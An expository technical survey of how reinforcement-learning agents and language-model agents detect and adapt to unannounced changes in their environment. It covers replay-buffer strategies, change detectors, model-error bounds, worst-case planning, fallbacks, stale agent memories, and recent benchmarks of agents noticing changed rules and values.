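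PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed because of their data. Both train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and the experimenters tried both keeping and clearing it at the change. With a large buffer that still held old records, DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the changed end point, where the true reward was now 1. The other end offered only 2, so the agent kept going to the wrong place. When the experimenters cleared the buffer, the model learned the new reward correctly but lost its knowledge of the rest of the space. Neural networks tend to have this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, when they train on data from only one region. A table doesn't, because correcting one entry doesn't change the others.

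An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest record when it is full. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues proposed a buffer that instead deletes the oldest record in the neighbourhood of each new record, once that neighbourhood holds a set number. To decide which states are neighbours, the agent first moves at random and trains a small network to place states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. The network then stays fixed.

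Each time the warehouse robot pushed a door, it would replace an old record of that door with the new one and keep its records of the other doors. This amounts to a separate sliding window for each place, measured in visits instead of time. The method needs no alarm, but the window for a place the agent seldom visits may hold records that are years old.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all passed the test. On the hill-climbing task, the Dyna agent needed about 30,000 records, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. In a small grid world, two large ordinary buffers nearly succeeded for a while because they held enough new records to correct the reward and enough old ones to preserve the rest. Performance fell again as the old records ran out.

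The researchers changed only the rewards, in worlds that were easy to explore. They point out that if the transitions changed, the distances between states could change too, and the agent would have to keep relearning which states are neighbours. A new wall, for example, can separate two places that used to be one step apart.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model as well as the data. Its agent groups states by the reward they give and learns a separate reward predictor for each group. When it receives a reward unlike any it has seen, it clears that group's records and retrains only that group's predictor. It adapted much faster than agents with the local buffer and used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. The LoCA tasks suit this design because their rewards divide the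 space into two end points and everything else.

Alver and colleagues also added a version of the test in which the transitions change because the ground around the first end point becomes slippery. Their agents passed this version too, but the result shows little about adapting to new dynamics. One of their designs freezes everything except one reward predictor after the change, so it passed without updating its transition model. It could do this because the slippery ground surrounds the end point that the agent should now avoid.

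### Yang's changepoint-aware agent

The experiment by Yang, in which a simulated walker faced stronger gravity, tested forgetting after a real change in dynamics. The agent is a version of DreamerV3 with a change detector and a rule for discarding data. The detector applies CUSUM to the error that the world model already computes while it trains, taking one reading every 100 frames. This error drifts even in a fixed world, because the agent is still learning. Yang therefore compares each reading with the mean and standard deviation of about a hundred recent ones, and updates a running total:

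S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

z is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the recent mean, and the alarm goes off when S passes 8. The moving baseline keeps slow drift from learning from setting off the alarm, but it would also hide slow wear in a motor. In three runs, the alarm went off 200 to 1,000 frames (two to ten readings) after gravity doubled, with no false alarms beforehand.

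To compare responses, Yang trained one agent until it walked well and then continued from that point in three ways. One copy kept its whole buffer of about 150,000 records and went on training. Another cut the buffer to the latest 10,000 records, so that new experience pushed out the remaining old data within about 10,000 frames, but kept the learned model. The third reset the part of the world model that predicts what happens next. All three kept their policy and the network that interprets observations. Yang tried two severe changes, doubled gravity and motors at half strength, and averaged the returns over three runs:

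| Change | Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | Kept everything | 268 | 256 |
| | Discarded old data | 323 | 459 |
| | Reset the dynamics model | 171 | 441 |
| Motors at half strength | Kept everything | 172 | 173 |
| | Discarded old data | 278 | 467 |
| | Reset the dynamics model | 183 | 440 |

The agent that kept everything did not recover in either case. It might have recovered later, since Yang stopped after 90,000 frames, when its buffer still held many old records. Discarding data and resetting the model performed about equally well by the end, but resetting performed much worse at first because the agent had to relearn how its body moves. In the first 30,000 frames, discarding data had the advantage in all three runs of both changes. The later difference was less consistent, and with weak motors it was 56, 23 and 2 points. None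 of the agents came near the return of about 900 from before the change, perhaps because walking is harder under these conditions.

Yang's account doesn't make clear whether the third agent, which reset its model, also discarded its old data. It describes resetting the model as a replacement for discarding data, but also describes the two responses as differing only in whether the agent keeps its learned dynamics. The results suggest that the third agent did discard its old data, because a fresh model trained mostly on records from normal gravity should have done no better than the agent that kept everything. If it did, the comparison shows that the old model is a useful starting point once the old data are gone.

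In the doubled-gravity test only, Yang also let the detector trigger the response instead of timing it to the known moment of the change. The agent recovered just as well. All the evidence comes from one simulated body and one trained starting agent, with three runs per condition, so it is too early to say how widely the result holds.

As described at the start, discarding old experience did harm when gravity rose by only half. The door example shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose the success rate of pushing the door drops from 95% to 94%. The old record is now off by one point, but an estimate from new pushes alone is likely to be less accurate until the robot has made about 560. If the rate drops to 85%, the estimate from new pushes is likely to be more accurate after 13, and if it drops to 50%, after two.

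A detector's alarm therefore doesn't determine how much to discard. A sensitive detector may correctly report the smaller rise in gravity and trigger a response that makes the agent perform worse. Yang suggests discarding more data when the detector's total is larger. An agent with enough memory could also keep the old data, train one model with them and one without, and use whichever predicts the new observations better. This takes more computation, but the agent could go back to using the old data if the alarm was false or the old conditions returned.

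## Planning while the model is in doubt

The robot still has to deliver parcels while it collects new experience, whatever old experience it discards. It therefore has to plan with a model that may be wrong, and a small error matters more the further ahead it plans.

### How errors grow along a plan

Suppose a model predicts the next step wrongly once in 200 steps. A ten-step plan then has a 95% chance of containing no wrong prediction, but a 200-step plan has only a 37% chance. After its first mistake, the model predicts from a situation the robot won't be in, so its later predictions may be wrong too.

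The simulation lemma limits how far such errors can distort the estimated value of a policy. Kearns and Singh introduced it in work on exploration, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it with its conditions. The world and the model have the same states and actions, and the agent follows the same policy in both. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. In every state, the model's expected reward is off by at most r, and the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states. Then, for every state,

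value error ≤ r / (1 − γ) + γε / (1 − γ)²

To prove the lemma, let E be the largest value error in any state. A state's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next states. The reward adds an error of at most r. Misplacing a share ε of the probability adds at most γε / (1 − γ), because the values of two states can't differ by more than 1 / (1 − γ). The values of the next states are off by at most E, which adds at most γE. So E ≤ r + γε / (1 − γ) + γE, and solving for E gives the lemma.

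With γ at 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100. If the model has the rewards exactly right and misplaces only 0.5% of the probability at each step, the lemma bounds the error at 49.5, just under half of that maximum.

Lobel and Parr found that this limit is too pessimistic. The classic proof adds a fresh error of ε at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced all of the probability. But a rollout that has already gone wrong can't go wrong for the first time again, and after 200 steps at least 37% of the probability is still in the right place. Counting this way, they proved a lower limit:

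value error ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − r) / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

| Probability misplaced per step | Classic limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

In general, the limit on the gap between a model's estimate of future reward and the true value cannot be lowered. A world with two states, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other none, shows this. The same example fits an unannounced change. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps running, and a new fault has a 0.5% chance per step of stranding it for good. Its old model still values the future at 100, but the true value is 66.9. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the two-state result that any improvement has to come from how engineers train the model, not from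 a sharper analysis of the gap.

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds. If the agent also uses the wrong model to choose its policy, that policy can do worse than the best one by up to twice the lemma's limit.

For a local change, the lemma is much too pessimistic. The faulty door opens on 50% of pushes when the model predicts 95%, so ε is 45%, and even the lower limit allows an error of 98 out of 100. The lemma treats the robot as if it were in the worst state at every step, but the robot reaches the door only once per trip, and the model underestimates the trip time by 19 seconds. To judge how much a suspected change matters, the robot needs to know how often its plan passes through the affected place.

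### Deciding when to stop a rollout

The best-known early answer was to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each rollout from a state the agent had visited and ran the model for only a few steps. Their first guarantee was strongest at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how well models predicted the behaviour of new policies, and found that models trained on more data did so more accurately. With that measurement included, the theory supported short rollouts.

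"When to Trust Your Model" (Janner et al., 2019) reports the best results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from lengthening rollouts from one step to 15 during training, although single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the agent learned less well from them, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. On the four-legged Ant, the agent did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

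A fixed rollout length can't adjust when the model is more accurate in some states than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduced MACURA, which ends a rollout when an ensemble's predictions of the next step disagree too much. The threshold is the disagreement on the first step after a real state, where the model should be most accurate, multiplied by a factor the designer chooses. MACURA learned faster than the method of Janner and colleagues and often reached a higher final score than the model-free method. A loose threshold let the agent exploit the model's errors. A very strict one also made learning unstable, perhaps because the agent then trained on too narrow a range of situations.

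A rollout can also accumulate many small errors without passing such a threshold. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces *Infoprop*, which adds up the information lost at each step and stops the rollout when the loss is too large, either at one step or in total. Infoprop also averages the networks' predictions in a way that removes much of the randomness their disagreement would add. In a 2026 overview of this work, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that after 11 minutes of real driving, a small unicycle robot trained with Infoprop clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller at racing.

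An agent can get a similar signal without an ensemble. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) compares several estimates of the same state's value. The first is the agent's stored value for that state. For the second, the agent runs its model for one step and uses the stored value of the predicted state. For the third, it runs the model for two steps, and so on. If the model and the stored values are both accurate, the estimates should agree. In a set of video games, they agreed on levels the agent had trained on and differed more on new ones. The difference shrank when the agent trained on more levels.

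Recent work has applied these ideas to world models, with mixed results. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) stops rollouts at an uncertainty threshold while training robotic world models on recorded data. This reduced computation, and long-range predictions stayed as good or improved. But Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that disagreement can be misleading in Dreamer-type models, which predict compact codes instead of joint angles and velocities. In 50-step rollouts on four simulated tasks, when a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, the model tended to steer it back towards familiar codes. Disagreement then fell, although the predicted body was still far from where the real one would have been. If the familiar codes corresponded to high-reward behaviour, the model also overestimated the reward.

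Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, likewise found that disagreement in a DreamerV3 model ranked its errors well only near the training data. Accurate reward predictions weren't a reliable sign of a good model either. Among five sizes of another world model, the largest predicted rewards almost as well as any, but it was the worst at predicting how actions moved the body, and its score collapsed when it was used for planning.

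### Agreement in an outdated ensemble

All these experiments used worlds that did not change. After the overnight fault, the robot's networks still agree on the old 95%, so MACURA would let rollouts continue through the door. Infoprop's derivation assumes that the model's errors average out to nearly zero wherever the agent uses it, but now every network is off by 45 points in the same direction. The method of Filos and colleagues has the same weakness. If the stored values put the short route at 31 seconds and the old model also gives 31 seconds, however many steps it is run, the estimates agree, but the true time is now 50 seconds.

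*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this weakness in systems that make risk decisions. If two models have learned from the same biased data, a systematic change affects both equally and they continue to agree. The paper doesn't test this on dynamics models, but the formulas for disagreement show why it should hold there too. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the disagreement score is the variance of the ensemble's predictions for a given state and action. The formula doesn't include what happened after the action, so the score can only change if the robot enters a different state, takes a different action or retrains its models.

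Retraining helps little at first. Suppose the robot makes 100 pushes on the faulty door, 50 of which fail, and retrains its ensemble on all 10,100 pushes. The networks' estimates of the success rate now average 94.6% and typically differ from that by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly as before. The prediction errors are much clearer evidence of the change, because 50 failures is about 20 standard deviations more than the five the model predicted.

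Disagreement can still reveal a change indirectly. Mittag and colleagues note that ensembles often disagree more when the dynamics have shifted. One likely reason is that the change pushes the agent into states it has rarely visited, as when stronger gravity makes a walking robot fall to its knees. The closed door does not put the warehouse robot in an unfamiliar state, because it has stood in front of one hundreds of times. The type of model also matters. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) tested a method that retrains copies of an ensemble on two batches of data and compares how much their members disagree. It worked well with neural networks but poorly with decision trees on nearly every data stream.

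### Signals that respond to a change

The most direct signal is prediction error, which an agent can accumulate with CUSUM as described earlier. But *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model's errors tend to rise late in an episode and around physical contacts, even when nothing is wrong. A test that compares errors before and after some moment in the same run may therefore report a change that had no effect. Comparing the errors with those at the same moment in a normal run avoids this. The choice of error matters too. Yang first tried the world model's surprise at each new step and found it too weak and noisy to trigger the alarm reliably, so the final detector monitors the model's training loss instead.

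Even with matched baselines, some changes are hard to detect. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Several were good at finding corrupted observations and sudden switches between regimes. Delayed observations were still hard to detect, as were changes in how the craft responded to its controls, which matter most to an agent planning its next action.

The ensemble can be used to detect a change if its members are trained on data from different periods. A model trained on the latest 100 pushes would put the faulty door near 50%, while one trained on the full record would still predict about 95%. That gap reflects both change over time and lack of data, so the robot would have to allow for the roughly five points of noise in an estimate from 100 pushes. If the robot has stopped using the door, neither model receives new data, and only a hazard rate can lower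 the robot's confidence over time.

A planner can also compare its plan with events as they happen. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Acting upon Imagination*, did this to avoid replanning after every step. One of their tests checks whether the latest prediction error is larger than usual. Another runs the model forward from the agent's actual state and checks whether the rest of the plan still leads to the intended result. The agent replans only when a test fails, which saved a great deal of computation with little loss of performance.

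After the world changes, replanning with the same model is not enough. If a robot pushes a door and it stays shut, replanning with that model produces the same plan, which is to push again. That is sensible after one failure, but after ten the robot should revise its model or use a planning method that allows for the model being wrong.

### Planning for the worst case

One such method replaces the single model with a set of models and chooses the plan that does best under the worst of them. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out how to do this for Markov decision processes. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set P(s, a) of allowed probabilities for the next state. The value of a state is then

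V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a), of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′) V(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and the sum runs over all next states s′. The agent picks the action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the least favourable probabilities in the set. With one model in every set, this is ordinary planning. Infra-Bayesianism, discussed earlier, makes sets of models part of a theory of belief, but here they are only a tool for choosing actions.

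Suppose the robot can cross a smooth floor in 20 seconds at high speed or 25 seconds at low speed. At high speed it tips over on one trip in 1,000 and then waits 1,000 seconds for somebody to set it upright. The designer thinks a worn or dusty floor could raise that rate to as much as one trip in 100. The robot never tips over at low speed.

| Speed | Average time on a normal floor | Average time in the worst allowed case |
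|---|---|---|
| Fast | 21 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Slow | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |

An ordinary planner drives fast and a worst-case planner drives slowly. Driving slowly adds four seconds to each trip on a normal floor and saves five on the worst allowed floor, so it is better on average only if the floor is in its worst state more than 44% of the time. A planner that can estimate this probability should use the estimate. Worst-case planning makes more sense when there is no sound basis for an estimate, or when one bad outcome would matter more than the average.

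The equation can also be too pessimistic about combinations of faults, because it lets the opponent choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. On a route with five doors, where any door's success rate might drop to 50%, the opponent breaks all five at once, and the expected delay from failed pushes is 100 seconds. If no more than one door is ever broken at a time, the worst-case expected delay is 24 seconds. Planning with that restriction is harder, because the planner must track which faults the opponent has already used.

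The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a related approach for policymakers who don't fully trust their economic model. Their decision-maker has one main model, and the opponent may use any other. But the opponent incurs a penalty of θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its model and the main one, so models that differ more from the main one have less influence on the decision. A smaller θ makes the decision-maker more cautious.

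On the smooth floor, with the penalty measured in seconds and θ at 1,000, the opponent raises the chance of tipping over from 0.1% to 0.27%. After the penalty is subtracted, the fast trip counts as 21.7 seconds, so the robot still drives fast. With θ at 300, the opponent raises the chance to 2.7%. The fast trip then counts as 28 seconds, so the robot slows down.

Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking how easily one could distinguish the two models using the available data. If the robot tipped over on 2.7% of trips, it would have a 94% chance of doing so at least once in 100 trips, compared with 10% on a normal floor. 100 trips without a fall would therefore make 2.7% look implausible. They would be only weak evidence against 0.27%, since a robot with that rate would complete 100 trips without a fall about three times in four.

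This is a reasonable way to limit caution when the world is fixed and the model is only approximate. It can fail after an unannounced change for the same reason that ensemble disagreement does. A longer record rules out more models of the old world, so the robot plans for smaller errors, but the record contains no evidence about a change after it ended. After 10,000 pushes on the working door, a set based on sampling error might run from about 94.5% to 95.5%, which leaves out the 50% fault. The designer therefore has to base the set on what could change, using sources such as repair records of similar doors.

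Any set of possible changes narrow enough to be useful will leave some out, and the cautious plan may then be the worse one. Suppose somebody installs a fire shutter that closes 22 seconds after the robot enters the passage. The robot gets through if it drives fast but is trapped if it drives slowly. The designer's set covered only tipping over, so the worst-case calculation left out this risk of driving slowly.

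### Reversible actions, fallbacks and pauses

When the robot can't list everything that might have changed, it can choose actions that would do little harm if its model were wrong. Suppose somebody may have renumbered the packing halls. Sending a parcel down a chute is five seconds faster than taking it by trolley, but getting it back from the wrong hall takes 2,000 seconds. With the trolley, the robot sees the mistake when it arrives and loses only 30 seconds. The trolley is faster on average once the probability of renumbering exceeds about 0.25%. If the first trolley arrives at the right hall, the robot learns that the numbers haven't changed and can go back to using the chute.

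An agent that judges an action to be reversible is making a prediction, which may be wrong. A door that used to open both ways may now open only inwards, so a robot that goes through to look around may be unable to return. The robot can more safely treat an action as reversible if it has recently undone that action, or if undoing it depends on few parts of the model.

A fallback policy is a simpler way of behaving that the agent adopts when it no longer trusts its usual one, such as driving slowly, keeping a wide distance from obstacles, or handing control to a person. Engineers have also started to train such safeguards from data. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe Dyna-SAuR, which trains a second policy as a filter that replaces a proposed action with the closest one that should avoid both failure and regions where the ensemble is uncertain. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures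 about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, although it offers no strict guarantee.

Such a filter works well when the danger is unfamiliar territory. But it relies on the same ensemble as the planner, so if familiar territory has changed and the ensemble is outdated, the filter may allow an action that is no longer safe. A fallback for unannounced changes should therefore depend as little as possible on the learned model. For a warehouse robot, a bumper switch that cuts the motors may protect better than the filter, even though it works only after contact.

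The robot can also stop and wait. On the smooth floor, suppose an alarm suggests a spill that would make the robot tip over on one fast trip in 20, so that a fast trip would take 70 seconds on average. The robot can continue at full speed, drive slowly, or stop for 60 seconds while a worker looks at the floor. If the worker finds a spill, the robot drives slowly from then on. Otherwise it returns to full speed. Ignoring anything the robot would learn from tipping over, the average total times are:

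| Probability of a spill | Trips left | Full speed | Slow | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 215 seconds | 250 seconds | 270 seconds |
| 1% | 200 | 4,298 | 5,000 | 4,268 |
| 50% | 10 | 455 | 250 | 290 |
| 50% | 200 | 9,100 | 5,000 | 4,660 |

When little work is left, the robot should continue as before if its suspicion is slight. If its suspicion is strong, it should slow down rather than stop, because waiting for the worker's answer would take more time than the answer could save. When many trips remain, stopping is best in both cases, though at a 1% suspicion it saves only 30 seconds in more than an hour. If tipping over could injure somebody, the robot should stop at a much lower level of suspicion.

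Stopping helps here because the worker provides new information. If nobody checks the floor, the robot will be just as uncertain after a minute, and it would do better to drive slowly and watch for signs of slipping. Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot that stops in a fire exit blocks it, and a quadcopter can't safely switch off its motors in the air. An unsteady machine like Hopper needs a fallback that keeps it balanced while it or somebody else works out what has changed.

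## How language-model agents handle unannounced changes

The warehouse robot's belief about its door is a single number that new pushes can correct. An agent that runs on a language model reads and writes text and sends commands to other software, and it holds its beliefs about its surroundings in several places rather than in one such number. Suppose such an agent books delivery trucks for the warehouse.

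The model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, normally stay frozen while the agent works. They may hold a good deal of knowledge about how the carrier's booking site worked when the developer collected the training data. The agent also relies on its context, the text given to the model, which includes its instructions and the pages it has opened. One of those pages may have shown ten minutes ago that the 2 p.m. slot was free. Many agents also keep files from one task to the next. These include notes, such as the carrier's phone number, and skills, which are reusable instructions for a job such as moving a booking.

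If a carrier redesigns its site, the model's weights stay out of date until the developer retrains it. The agent can work around the error once it has seen the new site, but it may repeat the mistake on the next task unless it makes a note. The agent's context can also go out of date. If somebody else takes a 2 p.m. slot, the agent's copy of the page still shows it as open. Notes and skills can last for months, so they have more time to become outdated. The agent doesn't normally have a hazard rate or a running total of prediction errors for any of these beliefs, so it has to work out which facts may have expired.

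### Outdated notes

Agents usually retrieve notes by how relevant they are to the task, but *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale note can remain highly relevant. For example, a search for a carrier's phone number will find its old number. Deleting every old note would lose useful information, because the old number may still explain where a call went in March.

*GLOVE* (2026) argues that an agent should treat each note in its memory as a hypothesis about how its environment behaves now, and check it against fresh observations. Letting old notes fade, or having the model reflect on them, doesn't test whether they are still true. A stale note may agree with everything else the agent remembers, just as the networks in an outdated ensemble agree with each other.

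*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later information made an earlier memory invalid. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. They also had trouble inferring that one change should invalidate related memories. For example, if a warehouse moves to another town, an agent's memories of its usual carrier and the travel times to its customers may also be wrong, even if nobody has said so.

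### A hidden rule that changes

*AdaExploreBench*, from October 2026, tests whether an agent can learn a hidden rule by experiment and then notice when it changes. In one of its 256 episodes, the agent plays a production planner. For each work order, it sees eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labour and the recent trend in the line's output. It then picks one of four responses, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere. Only three of the eight numbers affect which response is best. The rule may add them up, require all of them to meet a condition, require only one to do so, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows these four types of rule but not which one applies.

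The agent handles 12 batches of eight orders. Before each batch, it may probe by inventing up to 16 orders and seeing the payoff of every possible response to each. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule that determines the payoffs changes without an announcement. A different number replaces one of the three that matter, and the effect of one of the remaining two reverses. The agent still sees the payoffs it has earned, so it can notice that it is doing worse. But the benchmark removes completed orders from its context, so it has to probe to learn the new rule.

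In the table, accuracy is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones, with partial credit for responses that are nearly as good as the best. The recognition score measures how well the agent identified what had changed, also out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Different probes per episode | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 99 | 48 |
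| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53 | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 23 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change. Their accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch afterward, and in the last two batches it was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. Across all eight models, the agents described exactly the same rule before and after the change in 36% of episodes.

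When a change altered which numbers mattered, the agents identified it 34% of the time, but they identified only 11% of reversals. The scoring explains part of this gap, because a reversal counts as identified only if the agent had the direction right both before and after. But one of GPT-6 Sol's episodes shows that an agent can fail to use evidence it already has. At first, falling output called for a stronger response, and after the change rising output did. GPT-6 Sol invented two orders that differed only in this trend, and the payoffs favoured stronger responses when output was rising, but it kept the old rule. In the next batch it chose the strongest response to an order with sharply falling output, which earned −0.33, whereas a milder one would have earned 0.50.

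The experimenters also ran every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash under three other conditions. Without a rule change, average accuracy was 5.3 points higher. DeepSeek gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6, which is puzzling because its accuracy also fell when the rule changed. When the rule changed but completed orders stayed in the context, the agent got evidence without having to ask for it, and accuracy rose by an average of 10.3 points. Only Qwen3.8-27B did worse, losing 3.9 points. It probed less than half as much as before and almost never repeated an old probe, so orders from before the change may have misled it.

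In the third condition, the agents had to probe before every batch. The average number of different probes rose from 43 to 63 per episode, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. In the original test, models that probed more scored higher, with a correlation of 0.92 across the eight models. This may be because stronger models both probe more and make better use of the answers. For a given model, recognition tended to be better in episodes where it repeated more of its old probes after the change. The payoffs in this benchmark contain no noise, so a single repeated probe that returns a different answer proves that the rule has changed.

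### A value that changes after the agent has read it

In *AdaExploreBench*, a falling score can reveal the change. An agent that books an appointment may get no warning until after it has made a mistake. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests this case in a simulated workplace. The agent reads pages from mail, calendar and booking software, taking one action at a time. The software displays a value the agent needs, then changes it when the agent moves on to the next stage of the task. The agent can open the page with the current value at any time.

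In the clinic task, the agent must find and book an appointment that fits the information in the mail and calendar. The location of a session changes after the agent has seen it. Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings in three versions of the task. The confirmation page added nothing in the first version. In the second, it included a reminder to verify the session and a link to the original record. The third version also showed the current location.

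In the insurance task, the agent approves a payment equal to the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit. The limit changes after the agent reads it. For instance, if the limit falls from 1,000 to 600, the right payment on a claim of 900 with a deductible of 100 falls from 800 to 600. Three models each attempted ten claims, with and without being shown the current policy again before approval.

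| Task and model | Nothing added | Reminder and link | Current value displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claims, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claims, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The reminder made little difference in the clinic, and Opus 5 followed the link in only one of the 16 bookings. Displaying the location instead turned 13 failures into successes and caused no new failures. If the two versions were equally good, a result this one-sided would have a probability of about 1 in 4,000. The result remains statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues correct for all twelve of their tests.

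In the claims task, Opus 5 reopened the policy without a reminder in all ten runs, while Sonnet 5 did so in one. Opus 5 may have checked here and not in the clinic task because the instructions were worded differently. The claims instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which suggests that a policy can change and so works like a higher hazard rate. The clinic instructions contained nothing similar. Adding a similar phrase to them would be an easy way to test this explanation.

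Kadu and colleagues warn against using the table to rank models, since the tasks and the way each model received its pages differed. The samples are small, with one run per booking or claim in each version. Sonnet 5's improvement was statistically significant on its planned test but not after correction for all twelve tests, and Gemini's five extra successes were not significant even before correction. The value changed in every version compared, so the results show the effect of displaying information, not how much harm the change did. The agents were also limited to 48 actions in the clinic and 40 for the claims. Displaying the value saved them some actions, which may have contributed to the gain.

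### Rules that have to earn their authority

A better-designed agent would keep track of which beliefs it has tested. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, leave the language model frozen and give it a separate store of rules about its environment. Ordinary program code, not the model, decides which rules the agent may act on. Each rule has the form

condition and action → observable result

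In a simulated kitchen, one learned rule was that an agent can cool an object with the fridge if it is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. An agent without learned rules tried to cool a mug from across the room, which had no effect, and it never recovered within the 50 decisions it was allowed. With the rule, the agent walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions.

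A rule goes through several stages:

1. Before acting, the agent predicts the result. If the prediction fails, or if it lacks a fact that would affect its next decision, it proposes one or more rules that might fill the gap.
2. It tests them, either when a later task happens to provide the right conditions or by a deliberate experiment. It may experiment only if at least two plausible results would lead to different next actions. The code fixes in advance which results would count for and against each rule.
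3. The agent may act on a rule only after supporting evidence from at least two episodes with at least two different sets of objects. The event that suggested the rule is never enough by itself, and a success that the rule brought about doesn't count as new support.
4. When a prediction from the rule fails, the code first narrows the rule to the cases where the evidence still supports it. If too little evidence remains, it demotes the rule, so the agent stops acting on it but keeps the record. It retires the rule when repeated failures leave it without any support.

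Like de Heide's restriction on new hypotheses, the third stage has a drawback, because the agent needs extra observations before it can act on a true rule.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on an unannounced change in a small world with two rooms. The agent has 24 steps to unlock a door and lift a box in the far room. There are three keys. The red one matches the door but never works. The blue one works for the first 20 episodes, and the green one for the next 20. In the plain version, the agent only has to learn which key works. In the second version, it can lift the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In the third, the working key unlocks the door, but the agent has to put the key down before opening the door.

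All agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. The control relied only on the model's existing beliefs. WorldEvolver, an earlier system, updates its knowledge from failed predictions but doesn't require independent tests. The table gives the percentage of 60 episodes that each agent solved before and after the switch:

| Version | Control | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48, then 50 | 20, then 27 | 83, then 78 |
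| Door must be shut | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 62, then 95 |
| Door opens in two stages | 2, then 0 | 7, then 17 | 78, then 82 |

EvoBelief did better in the second half of the harder versions, possibly because its first-half average includes the episodes in which it was still learning from scratch. After the switch, it had to relearn only which key worked. On layouts that Wang and colleagues had not used in development, it solved 70% of episodes in the two harder versions, and the control solved 1%.

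In one run, the agent confirmed in episode 5 that the blue key opens the door, then discarded this rule because it left out whether the door was locked. It planned with a corrected rule from episode 6 until the switch. The blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and after the second failure the code stopped counting the old evidence. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 by experimenting, and in episode 26 it confirmed the rule for the green key.

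Removing either deliberate experiments or learned rules from the system cut its success rate from 79% to 0.4%. In another comparison, the agent ran experiments and learned rules but never carried out plans based on the rules. It still solved 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full system, because the experiments often brought it close to the box.

However, an agent allowed to act on a rule after a single confirmation did almost as well, solving 68% of episodes instead of 70%. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and note that actions in this world always have the same effect under the same conditions. One good test is therefore nearly as informative as several, which isn't true of the warehouse door. If two failures in separate episodes were enough to discard the old evidence, a robot that pushed a sound door once per episode would have a 60% chance of discarding a correct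 rule within 40 episodes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random effects would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts. CUSUM would be one candidate.

### Outdated skills and harmless changes

A skill can break even if nobody edits its document. The document may give the address of a web service, the version of a software package and the name of a setting, and any of these can change after it is written. An agent could check every address and version number before each use, but many of them don't affect whether the skill works. For example, a version change is harmless if the number appears only in a comment, but may stop the skill from working if the number is in an installation command.

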